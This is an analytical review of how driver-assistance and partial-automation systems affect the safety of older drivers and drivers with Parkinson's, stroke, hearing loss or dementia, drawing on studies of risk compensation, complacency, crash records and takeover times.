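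The stroke survivors' stopping times were less reassuring, averaging 6.3 seconds compared with 4.0 for the other group, though the difference could be chance. But the standard deviation was 11 seconds among the 22 survivors and 1.4 in the other group, so one or two survivors must have taken far longer than the rest. Automatic emergency braking might help those one or two a great deal while making little difference to most of the others.

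The right system therefore depends on what the stroke damaged. Lane keeping assistance could help someone with a weak arm, and automatic braking could help someone with a slow foot. Spoken instructions, which drivers with Parkinson's liked, might not work for a survivor who has trouble understanding speech. A driver who is numb on one side might not feel the seat vibrate on that side.

### Hearing loss

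Hearing loss should be the easiest of these conditions to design for. The driver can understand a warning and act on it, so the car only has to deliver it in a form other than sound.

Vibration looks like a good replacement for warning sounds. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* summarises earlier studies in which drivers who drifted out of their lane reacted faster to vibration than to sound. Vibration also worked better than sound or light as a warning of a rear-end crash. These results are about drivers in general, but people with hearing loss would probably gain at least as much, since they may not hear the sound at all. *Dynamic Vibrotactile Signals for Forward Collision Avoidance Warning Systems* adds that background noise can mask a warning sound even for drivers who hear well.

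Light is a less dependable replacement because it is easier to miss, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains. A display could show a driver with hearing loss that an ambulance is coming, but it would work better with a vibration that prompts the driver to look.

None of these studies tested a production car with vibrating alerts, such as a Ford or a Volvo, with drivers who have hearing loss.

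### When the driver may not understand the alert

A driver who may not understand an alert is safer in an emergency if the car brakes by itself. Suppose the sensors detect 90% of hazards, and a driver with dementia responds correctly to half of the alerts. Warnings would then help with 45% of hazards, while automatic braking could act on all 90%.

Automatic braking starts later than the warning. A false alert is only annoying, but a needless emergency stop can get the car hit from behind, so the system has to wait until a crash is almost certain before it brakes. A driver who doesn't understand the warning has to rely on the braking alone, which at higher speeds may make the crash less severe without preventing it.

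In many cars, pressing the accelerator hard overrides the automatic braking, so that the driver can overrule a false alarm. But a driver with Parkinson's who can't ease off the accelerator in time, or a confused driver who presses the wrong pedal, can also override the braking when it is needed.

Slowing the car gently before any danger is definite would give the driver more time without requiring them to understand a signal, and would do little harm if there turned out to be no danger. Saito, a researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, tested this on public roads with 108 elderly and younger drivers, in a car that slowed down near blind spots. The slower speed allowed drivers to check for hazards, and they became more wary. Drivers who used Dotzauer's green bars, by contrast, looked around less.

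Saito's results are for older and younger drivers in general, so they don't show how someone with dementia would react to a car that slows down for no obvious reason. That person might check the road or press the accelerator to get back up to speed. Braking and slowing can't correct most errors of judgement either. If a driver with dementia turns the wrong way onto a motorway, automatic braking might make a crash less severe, but it wouldn't get the driver off the wrong side of the road.

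## Do drivers become less careful when the car helps?

Drivers often become less careful when the car helps them, but this rarely cancels the whole benefit. Some drive faster or follow more closely when their car has better brakes. Drivers also look away from the road more when they use partial automation, which controls the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. It isn't clear whether cars with partial automation crash more or less often than cars with only warnings and emergency interventions.

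### Risk, difficulty and habit

In 1938, Gibson and Crooks predicted that better brakes wouldn't make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews the theories and experiments that followed.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the strongest version of this idea, which he called risk homeostasis. In his theory, drivers constantly compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and change how they drive until the two match. Suppose new brakes would prevent 30 of every 100 crashes if everyone drove as before. Under Wilde's theory, drivers would speed up or pay less attention until there were about 100 crashes again. Only a measure that made people accept less risk, such as a reward for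 years without a crash, would have a lasting effect.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the weaker claim that drivers trade some of their extra safety for speed or excitement. His theory doesn't predict how much they trade.

Ray Fuller, another psychologist, proposed that drivers respond to difficulty instead of risk. In his model, difficulty depends on the gap between the road's demands and the driver's capability, and drivers keep it within a comfortable range, mainly by changing speed. If he is right, drivers will adapt to a system only if it makes driving feel easier. They might go faster on a wet road with anti-lock brakes, which make the road easier to handle. An airbag shouldn't change how they drive, because it makes a crash less deadly without making driving easier.

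Fuller's model also explains why drivers with reduced capacity slow down or stay home after dark: they regulate their own driving to keep it manageable. A system that makes driving easier might lead them to drop these precautions. In Dotzauer's study, healthy older drivers drove faster when the system gave them advice about junctions, which fits this prediction.

A third explanation is complacency, in which drivers check on a system less the longer it has worked well. This can happen without drivers wanting more risk or noticing that they have changed. If complacency is the cause, new users should be careful at first and watch the road less as they gain experience with the system.

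These explanations can be hard to tell apart. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Supporters of Wilde's theory say that drivers felt in danger, took more care and then relaxed. But driving on the right was also difficult until people had practised it, so Fuller's model predicts the same pattern.

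Wilde's theory is especially hard to test because, as Vrolix points out, it doesn't say how to measure the risk people are willing to accept. If a safety measure permanently reduces crashes, a supporter can always say that people must have become less willing to accept risk.

### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

The best-known test of risk homeostasis took place in Munich. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking so the driver can still steer, and these brakes had done well in track tests. Aschenbrenner and Biehl explain in *Improved safety through improved technical measures* that researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986.

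The taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as those without them. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes. Some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated what the brakes could do in certain conditions.

This is weaker support for Wilde than it appears, because risk depends on how severe crashes are as well as how many there are. Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of taxis had different kinds of crash. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced the total harm. Taxi drivers also have an unusually good reason to drive faster when they have better brakes, because a quicker trip leaves time for another fare.

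In Oslo, researchers filmed taxis on the way to and from the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 km/h, the difference is about 13 metres. But nobody assigned the taxis to drivers at random, so drivers who like to follow closely may have been more likely to have anti-lock brakes.

Evans also examined ordinary drivers, using police reports from five American states. He compared the 1991 and 1992 model years of seven General Motors cars that had no anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. On wet roads, the cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind could have happened without drivers becoming careless, because a car that stops in a shorter distance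 is harder for the driver behind to avoid.

The risk of rolling over, relative to other crashes, was 39% higher. Drivers may have driven faster, or they may have kept control of the steering in an emergency and steered off the road. Several American studies from the 1990s found similar increases in single-car crashes. In a later analysis that Vrolix cites, only the increase in rollovers was still statistically significant.

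### Posts and lights on dark roads

Reflector posts stand along the edge of a road to show drivers where it goes at night. They are a safety measure, but they seem to have made some roads more dangerous. In Finland, researchers took 20 pairs of rural roads and put posts along one road in each pair, chosen at random. *Reflector posts* (Kallberg, 1993) reports that after dark on narrow, winding roads with an 80 km/h limit, drivers went faster, by as much as 5 to 10 km/h in places, and injury accidents rose by 40% to 60%. On better roads with a 100 km/h limit, the posts made little difference.

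The true increase may be smaller. Three of the comparison roads had unusually many accidents before the experiment, and accident numbers on such roads tend to fall by chance. When they fell, the roads with posts looked worse. If those three roads had started near the average, the estimated effect would have been about half as large.

Even half of that increase would count against Wilde's theory, which predicts that accidents return to their old level and stay there. A better explanation is that the posts made drivers feel safer than they were. The posts show the line of a bend, so a driver can take it faster, but they don't show a pedestrian or a patch of ice. Lane centering has a similar weakness, because a car that stays in the middle of its lane can feel safe even when it hasn't detected an object in the road.

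Street lighting lets drivers see both the road and what is on it. Norwegian researchers measured the speeds of 273,780 vehicles before and after new lights were installed on one road. Drivers went faster with the lights on and said they were a little less alert. Even so, lighting a dark road reduces injury accidents at night by 28% on average and fatal ones by 64%, according to a review that Vrolix cites.

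In a simulator study by Stanton and Pinto (2000), drivers went faster in the dark when they had a night-vision display. Whether this is dangerous depends on how well the display shows people and animals, and on whether the driver looks at it.

### Why drivers rarely compensate fully

To cancel out a safety measure completely, drivers would have to know roughly how much safer it makes them, and they can't learn this from experience. Suppose a new system reduces someone's crashes from one every 20 years to one every 40. No driver could notice that difference. Drivers react to changes they can notice, such as sharper brakes or a brighter road, and their reaction can be too small or too large.

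Many safety measures don't change how driving feels. When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers measured four kinds of behaviour, including speed and following distance, and found similar changes in both provinces, except that drivers in Newfoundland slowed down on expressways. If belts made people reckless, Newfoundland drivers should have sped up or followed more closely. The results fit Fuller's model better than Wilde's, because a belt lowers the risk of dying without making the car easier to drive.

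Automatic emergency braking also acts so rarely that most drivers get little sense of what it does for them. The 49% reduction that PARTS estimated for crashes with the vehicle ahead already includes the effect of any change in how people drive. If drivers had fully compensated by following more closely or paying less attention, the estimate would have been close to zero.

To become less careful, drivers must also have something to gain from it, such as a faster journey. Someone stuck in a queue can't go faster however good the brakes are, and an 80-year-old who drives slowly because fast traffic is frightening may not want to.

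### Attention while the car steers

Adaptive cruise control maintains the gap to the car ahead, so drivers have less opportunity to follow too closely. In an early simulator study, drivers using it went faster and followed more closely. But *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) cites research in simulators and on real roads that links it to longer gaps, less tailgating and less harsh braking. Even if drivers can't use the extra safety to go faster or follow more closely, they can still stop watching the road.

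In a 2004 experiment, drivers became less careful with adaptive cruise control alone. Eighteen people followed another car around a test track and had to press the brake whenever its brake lights came on. With adaptive cruise control, they responded within a safe time about a third less often. The effect was largest among people who scored high on sensation seeking, a measure of how much someone enjoys thrills.

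Partial automation also takes over the steering. Several studies that Cicchino cites used cameras to observe drivers in ordinary traffic. With the system on, drivers did other things more often than with it off, and they looked away from the road more often and for longer. A car at 110 km/h travels about 61 metres during a two-second glance at a phone.

One of these studies, by Dunn and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2021), compared drivers who owned cars that could steer and control speed with drivers who borrowed one for a few weeks. Owners were nearly twice as likely to be doing something distracting with the systems on as with them off, while borrowers were less likely to be distracted with the systems on. This is what we would expect from complacency, since the borrowers hadn't yet learned to trust the car.

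Other explanations are possible. The owners had chosen to buy these systems and were driving their own cars, so they may have differed from the newcomers in other ways. Drivers may also switch the system on because they want to read a message, in which case the system didn't cause the distraction. And people tend to use partial automation in easy traffic, where they might look at their phones anyway.

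Following the same people over time deals with the first problem. In one IIHS study, drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control. Two of the three groups in the four-week Volvo study by Reagan and colleagues also became more distracted over time. The frequent highway drivers were distracted from the start, which fits Fuller's model better than complacency that builds slowly. On a long, empty road, the driver may find supervising too easy and look for something else to do.

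IIHS also followed drivers in a Tesla for several weeks. Over time, some drivers learn to satisfy a car's attention reminders without paying attention.

Some evidence favors partial automation. In a study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less common with General Motors's hands-free system, Super Cruise, than when people drove manually in similar conditions. A driver who looks away for a moment while the car keeps a steady gap isn't necessarily in more danger than one who is watching but following too closely, though looking away becomes dangerous when the car meets something it can't handle.

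These studies provide little evidence about drivers with reduced capacity. When the car takes over the steering, it frees attention that a healthy driver can use on a phone. The same help might only make driving manageable for a driver with Parkinson's, who may have no attention to spare. That driver would have less reason to look for something else to do, but might still become complacent.

### When better automation makes drivers worse

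Some people think that improving partial automation can make it more dangerous. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) says that drivers become more complacent as the system gets better. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele, who runs a car-testing firm, says he expects Tesla's system to make a mistake eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles.

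Raffi Krikorian's crash illustrates the problem. He once ran Uber's self-driving division, where he trained people to take over when the cars made mistakes. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) describes how he crashed a Tesla while using its Full Self-Driving system, which is only partial automation despite its name. Electrek reports that he first used the system only on highways, then tried it on local roads, where it worked well and became a habit. His hands were on the wheel when the car hit a concrete wall.

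So expertise doesn't protect a driver from complacency. But a better system can still be safer than a worse one, even if the driver pays less attention. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, and the driver isn't paying attention during 10% of them. That leaves one unwatched mistake every 1,000 miles. If an improved system makes a serious mistake only every 1,000 miles, and the driver becomes so complacent that half of them go unwatched, that leaves one unwatched mistake every 2,000 miles, half as many as before.

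The better system in this example could be more dangerous only if the driver missed more than all of its mistakes, which is impossible. A smaller improvement could increase the danger, however. If mistakes became half as common but the driver missed five times as large a share of them, there would be one unwatched mistake every 400 miles. Complacent drivers may also be more deeply distracted, and so slower to recover when they do notice something.

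The more important comparison is with driving without automation. People who steer for themselves also make mistakes, but they are usually looking at the road. Only crash records can show whether driving is safer with automation or without it.

### The crash records of BMWs and Nissans

Cicchino, of IIHS, studied whether partial automation reduced crashes in two makers' cars. She used police reports from 17 American states between 2013 and 2022, covering Nissan Rogues built from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis built from 2013 to 2017. She used odometer readings to estimate how far the cars had travelled. She focused on motorways and similar roads, where people mostly use partial automation. The crashes it might prevent are those in which a car hits the one in front or drifts out of its lane, so she focused on these.

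The main question was whether cars with partial automation crashed less than those with only the matching crash avoidance systems. These are the differences, after adjustment for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year:

| Car and type of crash | Where | Difference with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the car in front | Motorways | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
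| Rogue, hitting the car in front | Slow roads | 43% lower | 59% to 20% lower |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | Motorways | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | Slow roads | 31% lower | 49% to 7% lower |
| BMW and Mini, leaving the lane | Motorways | 11% lower | 32% lower to 17% higher |

The BMW result could easily be due to chance. The BMWs with partial automation also had better emergency braking. Cicchino couldn't separate the two effects, so she didn't compare how often BMWs hit the car in front.

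The Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer crashes on motorways, but the automation may not be the reason. They also had fewer crashes on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, and the difference there was at least as large. The system can't have prevented many crashes on these slow roads, because below 37 mph the Rogue's lane centering works only when it is following another car, and people seldom use cruise control on residential streets. Something else about these cars or their owners must have made them look safer there, and it could also explain the difference on motorways.

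Better headlights may explain part of the difference in crashes. IIHS found that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, and the gap in motorway crashes where the car left its lane was largest in the dark, at 43%. But better headlights reduce single-car crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can't explain the whole gap. People who pay extra for partial automation may also be more careful drivers.

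The slow-road result is a good reason not to credit the system, but it doesn't prove that the system did nothing, because the odometer readings show how far a car went but not on which roads. Suppose people without partial automation do 30% of their driving on slow roads, and people who bought it for long motorway trips do only 20%. The second group would have a third fewer slow-road crashes per mile travelled overall, even if both groups drove equally safely. They would also drive more on motorways, which would hide part of any real benefit there.

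The study could also have missed a modest benefit because it didn't show when the system was on. In a trial of Volvos, drivers used partial automation for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. If a system halved crashes while running but ran for only 20% of those miles, motorway crashes would fall by about 10%. The study had only 69 motorway crashes in which a Rogue with partial automation left its lane, so a 10% difference would be hard to detect.

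Even a very good partial automation system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were of the relevant types and happened on interstate highways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all police-reported crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

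### Newer cars and Tesla's figures

These BMWs and Nissans were between five and eleven years old when the study came out in 2024, and their systems were early designs. Newer systems steer more smoothly and handle more situations, so they might prevent crashes that the older ones didn't, but there is still little independent evidence that they do.

A 2022 study compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise on motorways and reported no meaningful difference in crash risk. According to *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes in the United States, considers hands-free systems convenient but says they don't improve safety. The board says people rely on them too much and look at their phones and the car's screen. Its view is worth taking seriously because it examines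 crashes in detail, but investigators see only the cases that went wrong, so they can't tell how many crashes the systems prevent.

Tesla says its system makes driving much safer. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot in late 2022. According to Fortune (2026), this had improved to one every 6.36 million miles by the third quarter of 2025, and Tesla compared the figure with national crash statistics for other cars.

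The comparison is misleading if Tesla drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone. In 2021, interstates accounted for 26% of the miles Americans drove but only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about 38% of the average for all roads. A system that had no effect on safety would seem to reduce crashes by about 62% if drivers used it only on interstates.

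Tesla has also published crash rates for its own cars with Autopilot off. Using these as the comparison removes some differences between cars but not between roads. When the researcher Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving, the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. The newer figures need the same adjustment, though a smaller one if more people now use Autopilot in cities. A fair test would compare the same drivers on the same kinds of road, with Autopilot on and off.

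### When the driver thinks the system is on

A driver can also be wrong about whether the car is steering. This is an example of mode confusion, which means believing a system is in one state when it is in another. It differs from overreliance because the driver may know exactly what the system can do and still be wrong about whether it is doing it.

Kyle Shanahan, coach of the San Francisco 49ers, crashed his Tesla in July 2026. He was using Autopilot at about 20 mph when he dropped his phone and reached for it. Electrek's *49ers’ Shanahan crashed his Tesla on Autopilot reaching for his phone* reports that he looked away for about two seconds, and the car drifted into oncoming traffic and hit an SUV. At that speed, the car would have travelled about 18 metres in that time. Shanahan had a concussion and several broken bones, and the other driver wasn't seriously hurt.

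Shanahan doesn't know whether Autopilot was on at the time of his accident. In NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026), he said the system might have malfunctioned, or he might have knocked it off as he turned around. Carscoops says he wrongly assumed it was on, which may be right. This was mode confusion if he had knocked it off, or overreliance if it was still on and failed to keep the car in its lane. The car's records could probably show which happened.

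Drivers can easily turn off automatic steering by accident, because a firm pull on the wheel typically stops it so that they can take over quickly. In some cars, the cruise control stays on. The car then keeps its speed and its distance from the car in front, and on a straight road it may stay in its lane for a second or two. A driver who is looking down for a phone would feel almost no difference.

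Complacency makes this worse. Shanahan had used Autopilot for nine years and said he had "zero worries" about it at low speed. Someone who trusts the system that much has little reason to check the dashboard before looking away, whereas a newcomer might check every time.

Most cars show whether the automatic steering is on with an icon or a change of colour, and often make a sound when it switches off. A driver with impaired contrast sensitivity may not see the icon, and one with hearing loss may miss the sound. A driver with early dementia could notice both and not remember what they mean. Vibrating the steering wheel when the automatic steering stops would help the drivers with impaired vision or hearing, but probably not the driver with dementia.

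## Can an older or impaired driver supervise partial automation?

Healthy people in their sixties and seventies can usually take over when a car alerts them to, though often more slowly than younger drivers. But partial automation also makes errors without warning, and the driver has to notice them. There is very little evidence on how well older drivers do this, and apparently none on drivers with a diagnosed illness.

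### The work that automation leaves behind

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display that rarely changes. Industrial plants therefore need alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, drivers can probably touch the wheel when the car reminds them to without paying attention to the road.

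Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without practice and because good decisions depend on knowing what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over can't do that. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

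Drivers have some advantages over plant operators. There is more to see on a road than on a dial, and most drivers still do plenty of steering. In the Volvo trial, people used partial automation for no more than a fifth of their motorway miles on average, so their skills should fade slowly. But a plant operator may have several minutes to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response was adequate for failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

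Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and roadworks close the lane ahead. The cones lead to the left, but the old white line continues straight, and the car may follow the line. The driver has to see the cones, realise that the car won't move over, check the next lane and steer.

A driver who thinks slowly is late at each step of supervising the car. Supervising also adds the work of predicting what the car will do, whereas people who steer for themselves know where they are about to go. A supervisor has to wait long enough to be sure the car is wrong, while leaving enough time to correct it. A slow driver could sensibly take over at the first sight of any traffic cones.

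A driver with poor sight may not see the automation's errors. Worn markings on a wet road are hard to see with impaired contrast sensitivity, and the car's camera has trouble detecting them too, so the driver is most likely to miss an error in the conditions that cause it. Someone with left hemianopia won't see cones narrowing the lane from the left without scanning that way, and may scan less when the car is holding its lane.

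Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. In a tightening bend, lane centering keeps the car in the middle of the lane by turning the wheel further, until the system reaches its limit. Drivers who react slowly most need an early sign of trouble, but they may not get one.

### Takeovers with and without a request

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* separates planned handovers, in which the car signals the driver to take over, from silent failures, in which it gives no alert and the driver has to notice the failure unaided. A silent failure can happen because the car has reached a limit it can't detect or has failed to recognise something in the road.

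Most experiments test takeover requests. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, which reported 520 average takeover times. The car issued a request in 486 of these cases, and only 62 of the 520 involved Level 2 automation. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 83 metres.

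When researchers tested drivers with and without a request to take over in the same study, the request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster on average. Across separate experiments, drivers who got a request were slower, averaging 2.75 seconds compared with 2.40 for those who got none, but those experiments differed in other ways. Tests of Level 3 systems usually included a request and gave people more time, and people with more time tend to use it.

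The averages also leave out drivers who never took over. This matters most for silent failures, because a driver who doesn't notice the error has no takeover time to record.

Real cars sometimes give a takeover request too late to be useful. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Hardly anyone could respond in that time, so the driver would have to spot the problem without help.

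Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) found an even later warning when they drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road (*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*). Such systems are not allowed to exceed 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which at 100 km/h is too little for a bend with a radius of less than about 260 metres. The car can then run wide into the oncoming lane, and the message to take over appeared only after it had crossed the centre line.

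Paula and colleagues reproduced this error in a simulator with 32 drivers, and none of them stayed in their lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they had to get their hands back to the wheel. A surprised driver who is already steering is expected to take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. A task that all 32 drivers failed is too hard for people in general, whatever their age or health.

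### What a slower takeover costs

At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres each second, so a driver who takes over 1.5 seconds later than another travels about 46 metres further first. Suppose a lorry has stopped 150 metres ahead, the car doesn't detect it, and the driver eventually brakes at 7 m/s²:

| Speed | Takeover time | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 2.7 s | 149.2 m | Stops just short |
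| 110 km/h | 4.2 s | 195.0 m | Hits the lorry at about 90 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 4.2 s | 149.6 m | Stops just short |

The 1.5-second delay is illustrative, not a measured difference between age groups. It turns a near miss into a crash that would probably be fatal, but a driver who had set the cruise control 20 km/h lower would still stop in time.

### Does age slow takeovers?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) tested partial automation in a simulator with 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) and 40 younger ones (average age 37.2). Dangerous events occurred after 7.5 and 38.5 minutes, the second of which was past Bainbridge's half-hour limit for sustained attention. The older drivers took longer to take over, braked or swerved more sharply and wandered more in their lane. They were also less drowsy than the younger drivers,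 so sleepiness can't explain why they did worse.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of age in their meta-analysis. Six of its studies compared a younger and an older group, but in one of these the "older" group had an average age of only 37. With six studies, the statistical test could give a significant result only if all six differences were in the same direction. The result is therefore weak evidence that age has no effect.

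Takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. When nothing is urgent, people sensibly check their mirrors and shift in their seats before taking over. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may take over promptly even when they don't have to, and may be less absorbed in other activities beforehand. A cautious 70-year-old who starts at once can match a quicker 25-year-old who finishes a sentence first. However, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, note that older people often do worse after a takeover request, especially if they were doing something else.

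People who volunteer for simulator studies tend to be healthy, and Zhang and colleagues call for experiments with drivers over 80. A request to take over also means the driver doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, the step at which poor sight or slow thinking may do the most harm. An experiment with healthy 67-year-olds and a loud request could therefore find no difference even if many 80-year-olds would miss a silent failure.

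Older drivers may also avoid trouble by driving more slowly. Antin, Klauer and colleagues, in *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, recorded 14 people aged 70 to 79 and 82 people aged 25 to 54 during their first three hours of using partial automation on real roads. The older drivers drove 5.2 mph slower on average, but they exceeded the speed limit more often with the system on than when it was available and switched off.

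The higher speeds could be behavioural adaptation, though Antin and colleagues also mention the car's default settings, and people may switch the system on when traffic is moving fast. If the system does cause the higher speeds, it weakens one of the precautions that make up for slow reactions, namely driving slowly.

### Drivers with a diagnosed impairment

The few takeover experiments on people with a diagnosed impairment come mostly from one simulator in Toronto, and all of them use takeover requests. The test that found no significant difference between seven people with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia and 20 others was part of the Toronto project. An earlier report on the project, *Conditionally Automated Vehicles and Cognitive Challenges* (Hajian, Ye and colleagues, 2025), included only one person with mild cognitive impairment.

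In the larger test, Hajian and colleagues also found that all drivers reacted faster on bends than on straight roads but strayed further from the lane, most of all at highway speed. Drivers can therefore take over quickly and still steer poorly. Paula and colleagues found real systems failing on bends, which are difficult even for healthy drivers who get a request to take over.

Hajian, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving*, filmed five people with cognitive impairment and 18 healthy older people as they took over control from the automated system. Software rated how pleasant and how intense their facial expressions were. When driving was more demanding, the healthy group's expressions became more intense. The impaired group's expressions were less intense and more positive in several situations.

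The researchers suggest that the impaired drivers may have been less aware of the situation. But dementia can also make people's faces less expressive, so a driver who looks calm may still understand the danger. And with five people, one or two unusual expressions could account for much of the difference.

These participants were also better placed than many drivers with dementia. They could take part only if they had no movement or sensory problems and either held a licence or had given up driving within the past 18 months. They practised a takeover on an earlier visit and could repeat it until they were comfortable. In each 12-minute drive, the car made four takeover requests, each with a sound and a visual signal. Taking over is much harder for a driver who last did so three weeks ago and gets no signal.

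In a handful of studies that Zhang and colleagues combined in a meta-analysis, people who had their eyes closed beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer to take control than people who had stayed alert. At 110 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in that time. The researchers couldn't measure the effects of alcohol or fatigue because few studies recorded the driver's state.

Two literature searches found no test of silent failures in drivers with any diagnosed impairment, or in older drivers as a group. Such a study would be difficult to run because each driver can be surprised only once or twice, so it would need many participants.

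### The case for letting the car help

A driver who supervises partial automation poorly might still be safer with it than without it. If someone with Parkinson's disease often drifts out of lane when driving manually, a system that nearly always holds the lane could prevent more harm than its occasional failures cause.

Some evidence suggests that older or impaired drivers can supervise partial automation. Giang and colleagues cite a review in which five studies found that systems that take over part of the driving improved older adults' speed control, lane keeping and braking, and made driving less stressful. In their own road trial, adaptive cruise control helped drivers with Parkinson's disease on the highway.

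The Toyota in that trial only nudged the steering when the driver began to drift, so the driver had to steer the whole way. The trial is good evidence for cruise control, but it provides little evidence of whether these drivers could watch a car that steers itself and catch its mistakes.

As a compromise, a driver who is slow to work the pedals but steers adequately could use adaptive cruise control and leave lane centering off. Steering would keep them involved, and their hands would already be on the wheel in an emergency. They could still pay too little attention, as drivers in general sometimes do with cruise control alone.

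Giang and colleagues expected Levels 0 to 2 to help people with Parkinson's, but thought Level 3 might bring more risks than benefits because the driver must be ready to take over at any time. A Level 2 driver must also be ready, and may get no request to take over, so Level 2 is safer in this respect only if the driver keeps watching.

Older drivers seem to watch the road better than younger ones, at least at first. In the study by Antin and colleagues, older drivers looked away from the road less often and for shorter periods, and they were less likely to do other things while the system was on. Both groups did the riskiest activities, such as using a phone, about equally often.

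These results come from only 14 older people, who drove in a largely suburban and rural part of Virginia, while the younger group drove in and around Washington, DC. The older drivers also never exceeded three hours of use in six weeks, so nobody knows whether they would have stayed as watchful after a year. Drivers can also look at the road without noticing a problem.

Whether partial automation makes driving less tiring is also uncertain. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Reducing the work of driving could help someone who finds it exhausting, but a driver who struggles to stay awake may need the activity.

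None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare the same impaired people driving by hand and with partial automation, counting both their own errors and the system errors they failed to catch.

### What training can and can't repair

Many drivers don't know what their car can't do, and training might fix that. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance. They randomly assigned 12 to read extracts from owners' manuals, 12 to study a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and 12 to practise in a simulator.

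The training lasted about half an hour. The simulator group faced eight situations that these systems handle badly, including a motorcycle ahead, a stationary car, fog, a sharp curve and a lane closed by cones. Everyone took a quiz before the training and another right after it. They took a third within about a week, after a road drive of 30 to 40 minutes.

The study's statistical model gives these estimated scores for a middle-aged woman:

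| Training | True/false: before → after → later | Multiple choice: before → after → later |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' manuals | 64% → 92% → 89% | 17% → 66% → 63% |
| Illustrated guide | 68% → 86% → 89% | 16% → 83% → 76% |
| Simulator | 64% → 75% → 81% | 24% → 64% → 66% |

All three groups learned a lot, and older people didn't score significantly lower than middle-aged ones. The study concludes that the illustrated guide worked best, but its advantage over the manuals was significant only on multiple-choice questions asked right after training. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the same quiz again.

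On the road, people who had used the guide switched on lane keeping about 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and cruise control about 1.45 times as often. The researchers treat this as safer use. It might be, if people were switching the systems off for difficult stretches and on again afterwards, but they might just have been more willing to use them.

Older drivers left lane keeping on for about 36 seconds longer at a time and cruise control for about 45 seconds longer. The researchers didn't measure takeovers, so the results can't show whether anyone became better at supervising the systems.

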